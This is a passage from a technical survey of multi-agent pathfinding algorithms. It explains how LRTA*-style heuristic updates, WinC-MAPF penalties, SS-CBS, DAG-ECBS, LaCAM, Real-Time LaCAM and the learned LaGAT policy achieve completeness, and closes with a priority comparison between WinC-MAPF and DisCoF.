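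Suppose an agent at vertex S can step to D or to U. D is a dead end separated from the goal by a thin wall, and U is the start of the way round. The agent's first estimates of the distance to the goal ignore the wall, so they are 1 from D, 2 from S and 3 from U. With fixed estimates, it would walk back and forth between S and D forever. Under LRTA*, the estimate for D rises to 3 when the agent turns back. Back at S, the estimated distance to the goal is now 4 through either neighbour. If the agent tries D again, the estimate for D rises to 5, and the agent then returns to S and moves to U.

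The proof that this always works is by contradiction. If the agent circled forever, every lap would raise some vertex's estimate, because otherwise each estimate would be larger than the next one all the way round and back to the first, which is impossible. But estimates that start no higher than the true distances never exceed them, so they can't keep rising. The proof holds only if the map is finite, every step has a positive cost, and the agent can reach the goal from everywhere.

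### Raising the cost of a configuration

WinC-MAPF (Windowed Complete MAPF), which Veerapaneni and colleagues released in 2024 and published in 2025, applies this update to configurations. The estimate $h(C)$ of a configuration $C$ starts as the sum of the agents' distances to their goals. The planner picks the configuration $C'$, one window ahead, that minimises $c(C,C') + h(C')$, and then updates

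$$h(C) \leftarrow \max\bigl(h(C),\; c(C,C') + h(C')\bigr).$$

Each agent's step costs 1, except that resting at its goal is free.

The corridor with the pocket shows the update at work with a window of one step. Ties go to the option that leaves A closer to its goal:

| Step | A | B | Estimate on arrival | Estimate after update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
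| 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| 5 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| 6 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| 7 | P | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 8 | P | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 9 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | 5 | 1 | 0 | – |

At step 3, A has pinned B against the end of the corridor, which is where PIBT deadlocks. Waiting totals 2 + 5 = 7 and moving A back to 3 totals 2 + 6 = 8, so the agents wait. This raises the estimate to 7, so waiting again would total 9, and A backs off instead. B doesn't follow it to 4 because the estimate for A at 3 and B at 4 has risen too. After one more wait, A enters the pocket and B gets past. The agents take 11 steps when 6 would be enough, and the sum of costs is 21 instead of 11.

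### Groups of agents

Updating whole configurations is enough for completeness, but it would be very slow. Suppose A and B are jammed in the corridor while C wanders around a hall of 50 cells. The same jam then appears in 50 different configurations, one for each position of C, and the planner may have to raise the estimate of each one.

WinC-MAPF instead attaches the increase, called a heuristic penalty, to the group of agents that block one another. The penalty for A at 4 and B at 5 then applies wherever C is. The planner forms groups so that no agent in one group prevents an agent in another from making a better move. The estimate for a configuration is the sum of the distances plus the penalties of matching groups that share no agents.

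Veerapaneni and colleagues prove that all agents eventually reach their goals, if a solution exists, under these conditions:

- The graph is finite and undirected.
- The initial estimates are the exact single-agent distances.
- The planner always finds the choice with the smallest $c(C,C') + h(C')$.
- It identifies the groups correctly.

The main step of the proof shows that a group's estimated cost never exceeds its true cost. If an update made the estimate too high, the group would have had a better move. An optimal planner would have chosen that move unless an agent outside the group blocked it, but an agent that blocks the group belongs to it. Endless cycling would push some estimate above the true cost, so the agents can't cycle forever.

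The theorem does not cover unsolvable instances. In the corridor without the pocket, the estimates would rise forever, so WinC-MAPF is solution complete but never reports failure. The conditions also do not specify which penalties to apply when overlapping groups match. This choice matters in practice, and finding the best combination is NP-hard. An early version of the planner applied a penalty for two agents first and then could not apply a larger one that covered the same two and a third. The agents stayed deadlocked while the larger penalty kept growing unused.

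### Single-step CBS

Even the best single step is hard to find, since $n$ agents on a grid have up to $5^n$ joint moves and any of them could carry a penalty. Veerapaneni and colleagues' planner, Single-Step CBS (SS-CBS), uses CBS to search for this step. Ordinary CBS relies on each agent minimising its own cost, but a penalty depends on a combination of agents' positions. In one example with two agents, adding the penalties after both have chosen leads to a configuration with an estimate of 54, while adding them as each agent plans leads to one with 25. The best configuration has an estimate of 5.

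SS-CBS treats a penalised combination as a kind of collision. For a group of $K$ agents, it creates $K$ child nodes that each ban one agent from its position, and another child that keeps all $K$ agents in their positions and incurs the penalty.

On three small, congested maps where windowed CBS failed with every window, SS-CBS solved every run in five of the six settings and 95% in the sixth. Each setting had 20 runs with a one-minute limit. CBS with all the standard improvements, planning entire paths, solved 90% of the runs in the easiest setting and none in the others.

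The solutions were very long. Four agents in a tunnel had a cost of about 7,500, when the minimum according to *LaCAM* is 53. Seven agents on a chain of loops had a cost of about 11,000 (minimum 121), and six at a connector about 450 (minimum 80). SS-CBS escapes a jam by moving through a series of bad configurations until their estimates are high enough, and the theorem gives no useful bound on how long that takes.

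On four larger benchmark maps, SS-CBS did better than windowed CBS almost everywhere, with solution costs only 2–8% higher. Most steps took less than 0.1 seconds to plan, but a few in congested places took more than ten seconds. Every failure came from these slow steps, so the completeness guarantee did not help within the time limit.

### Settling for nearly optimal steps

A planner that accepts any step within a factor $w$ of the best would be faster, but the proof breaks if the factor applies only to the total cost. *Dynamic Agent Grouping ECBS* (Zhang, Veerapaneni and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two groups whose best costs are 10 and 40. With $w = 2$, any total up to 100 is acceptable, so the groups may cost 30 and 45. The first group then costs three times its best, and the update could raise its estimate above the limit the proof needs.

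The planner, DAG-ECBS, therefore plans for each group separately. Each agent starts as its own group. If the plans of two groups collide, or together match a penalised combination, the planner merges the groups and plans again. The plan for each final group costs at most $w$ times that group's best cost. The estimates start at $w$ times the distances and never exceed $w$ times the true cost, so the agents still cannot cycle forever.

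Zhang and colleagues tested windows from 1 to 32 steps and factors from 1 to 5 on four maps, with one minute of planning time per instance. DAG-ECBS handled more agents than SS-CBS, even with a window and a factor of 1. The two should find equivalent solutions at that setting, so DAG-ECBS probably did better there because planning small groups separately is quicker.

They also compared DAG-ECBS with windowed ECBS, which uses the same kind of approximate search without penalties. On a cluttered 32 × 32 grid and a warehouse, DAG-ECBS did better at every window length. On two larger game maps, it lost its lead at long windows because the groups grew large and planning for them ran out of time. Planners that compute entire paths, such as LaCAM, still solve more instances than either.

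### How LaCAM tries every successor

LaCAM searches through configurations before any agent moves, using PIBT to generate one successor at a time. Each time the search returns to a known configuration, it adds a constraint on where some agent must go next.

LaCAM organises the constraints for each configuration as a tree. The first attempt to generate a successor has no constraints. Later attempts fix one agent's move, with one attempt for each place it could go, then combinations of two agents' moves, then three, and so on. Once the constraints fix all $n$ agents' moves, only one successor is possible, so the search eventually tries every successor of every configuration it reaches, which makes LaCAM complete.

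In the corridor with the pocket, suppose that A always chooses first. PIBT takes the search to A at 4 and B at 5 and then suggests that both stay there. LaCAM now constrains A:

1. A cannot move to 5, because B could only leave by swapping with it. Staying at 4 changes nothing.
2. If A must move to 3, B follows to 4. The search has been in this configuration before, so it continues from there with a constraint on A.
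3. If that constraint sends A into the pocket, B enters 3. This configuration is new, and from here PIBT takes both agents to their goals.

The resulting plan has only six steps because the detour to the end of the corridor occurs only during the search. If the search tries other constraints first, it takes longer and may find a longer plan.

Fixing agents one at a time works badly when several pairs have to trade places in narrow corridors. In an instance designed to show this, LaCAM needed 128 iterations for two agents, 23,907 for four and 287,440 for six, because the search explores many configurations that differ in the position of only one or two agents. LaCAM also solved every instance on a benchmark warehouse with aisles two cells wide, but often failed on a similar one with aisles one cell wide.

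*Goal-Branching LaCAM* reduces the problem by giving blocking agents temporary goals, which the search tries as extra branches. On three maze and room maps with agents in 60–90% of the free cells, it solved 89% of the instances, compared with 44% for LaCAM*, a version of LaCAM that keeps improving its solution. On instances that both solved, its solutions had a 15–22% higher cost than those of LaCAM*.

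### Moving before the search has finished

LaCAM loses its completeness guarantee if it restarts its search after every step, because each new search can go through the same configurations as the last. *Real-Time LaCAM* (Liang, Veerapaneni et al., 2025) solves this by keeping one search tree for the whole journey. In each round, the planner extends the tree until its time is up, and the agents take one step towards the newest configuration in it. The planner then makes the agents' current configuration the root of the tree by reversing the link they just travelled. This works only if agents can retrace their steps, so it needs an undirected graph.

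Since the tree holds the same configurations and constraints as LaCAM's, the planner is complete for the same reason. With limits between 0.01 and 100 milliseconds per round, it solved as many benchmark instances as ordinary LaCAM, in about the same total planning time. A version that restarted its search each round did very badly on the harder maps with a limit of a millisecond or less.

This makes the agents travel farther, because they carry out the search's mistaken moves. On some maps, their paths are 10 to 100 times as long with the shortest planning limits as with longer ones.

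Liang and colleagues also compare constraints with the penalties of WinC-MAPF. A penalty discourages a configuration without determining which agent should move, whereas a constraint moves a particular agent. Constraints also work with a fast, imperfect planner such as PIBT, while penalties require optimal or near-optimal steps.

### A learned policy inside the search

PIBT normally ranks an agent's moves by distance to the goal. LaGAT, the planner in *Graph Attention-Guided Search for Dense Multi-Agent Pathfinding*, ranks them with a neural network and runs LaCAM on top. The network learns by imitating solutions from lacam3, a highly tuned version of LaCAM. It trains first on 21,000 general instances and then on 1,000 from the map where it will be used.

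LaGAT checks for deadlocks and livelocks by looking back over the most recent configurations, usually fewer than three. If an agent's position and neighbours have recurred, LaGAT returns to the earlier configuration and ranks that agent's moves there by distance instead. It also discards the constraints it has tried at that configuration and starts trying them again.

Discarding constraints does not threaten completeness, because it cannot go on forever. An agent that loses the network's guidance at a configuration never gets it back there, so discarding can happen only once per agent at each configuration. LaCAM then works through all the constraints as usual.

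The guarantee comes entirely from this search, not the network, so the check doesn't have to catch every livelock. If the check misses a longer cycle, some configuration recurs and the constraints force the search out of the cycle. PC2P's deadlock test isn't backed by such a search.

The network improves the quality of the solutions. In dense warehouses, mazes and rooms, with 30 seconds per instance, LaGAT took longer than lacam3 to find its first solution, but that solution was better. LaGAT's solutions were still better after both planners had used the remaining time to improve theirs. On a dense random map with the most agents tested, LaGAT solved 93.75% of the instances and lacam3 solved 75%. On large, sparse maps, LaGAT's first solutions were slightly worse than lacam3's. Removing the network, either stage of its training, the livelock check or the search meant that LaGAT could no longer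 combine a high success rate with good solutions.

The same search can solve other problems if it uses a different planner. *Distance-Constrained Unlabeled Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (Suzuki, Tamura and Okumura, 2026) adapts it to interchangeable agents that must always keep a minimum distance from one another. Deciding whether a solution exists is PSPACE-complete for this problem, but the paper's planner handled hundreds of agents in practice.

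### What still needs a central planner

The theorem for WinC-MAPF assumes one planner that knows every agent's position. Some of the work could be distributed, since each agent can compute its own distances and the members of a group could store their penalties among themselves. DAG-ECBS already starts from single agents and merges those that collide, much as DisCoF forms its groups. Zhang and colleagues believe that a decentralised version is feasible.

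The difficulty is the distance over which agents would have to communicate. Two agents that compete for a vertex in the next step are at most two moves apart. But a planner also has to steer agents away from penalised combinations, and two agents four moves apart can reach one of those in a single step. They then form a group that may itself be penalised, and that penalty affects agents even further apart. So no fixed range is obviously enough, although relayed messages might help.

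LaCAM is harder to distribute. The PIBT part of LaCAM needs only messages between neighbours, and a network like LaGAT's uses a local view and messages from nearby agents. But LaCAM must also check whether the whole configuration has occurred before, which no agent can tell from its surroundings. Wilt and Botea's area controllers can do this by comparing the times at which each area looked the same. The agents would also have to agree on which imagined configuration the search had reached and whose move to constrain next. This is possible with enough messages, but every step of the search would involve the whole map.

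### Was WinC-MAPF the first?

Veerapaneni and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, no earlier windowed planner had a completeness guarantee. They do not cite DisCoF, which Zhang, Kim and Fainekos presented ten years earlier as a "window-based approach" with an analysis of its completeness. DisCoF's window is the agents' sensing range, as Kim and colleagues explain in the DisCoF+ paper.

DisCoF's completeness claim depends on its coupling groups, which bring their members all the way to their goals, whereas WinC-MAPF never plans beyond its window. WinC-MAPF can fairly be called the first planner to guarantee completeness using only short windows, but the broader statement that nobody had addressed completeness in windowed planning is wrong.

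WinC-MAPF also has a more detailed proof than DisCoF and covers every solvable instance on an undirected graph, including those with fewer than two blanks. But DisCoF's agents do not need to know where all the other agents are.
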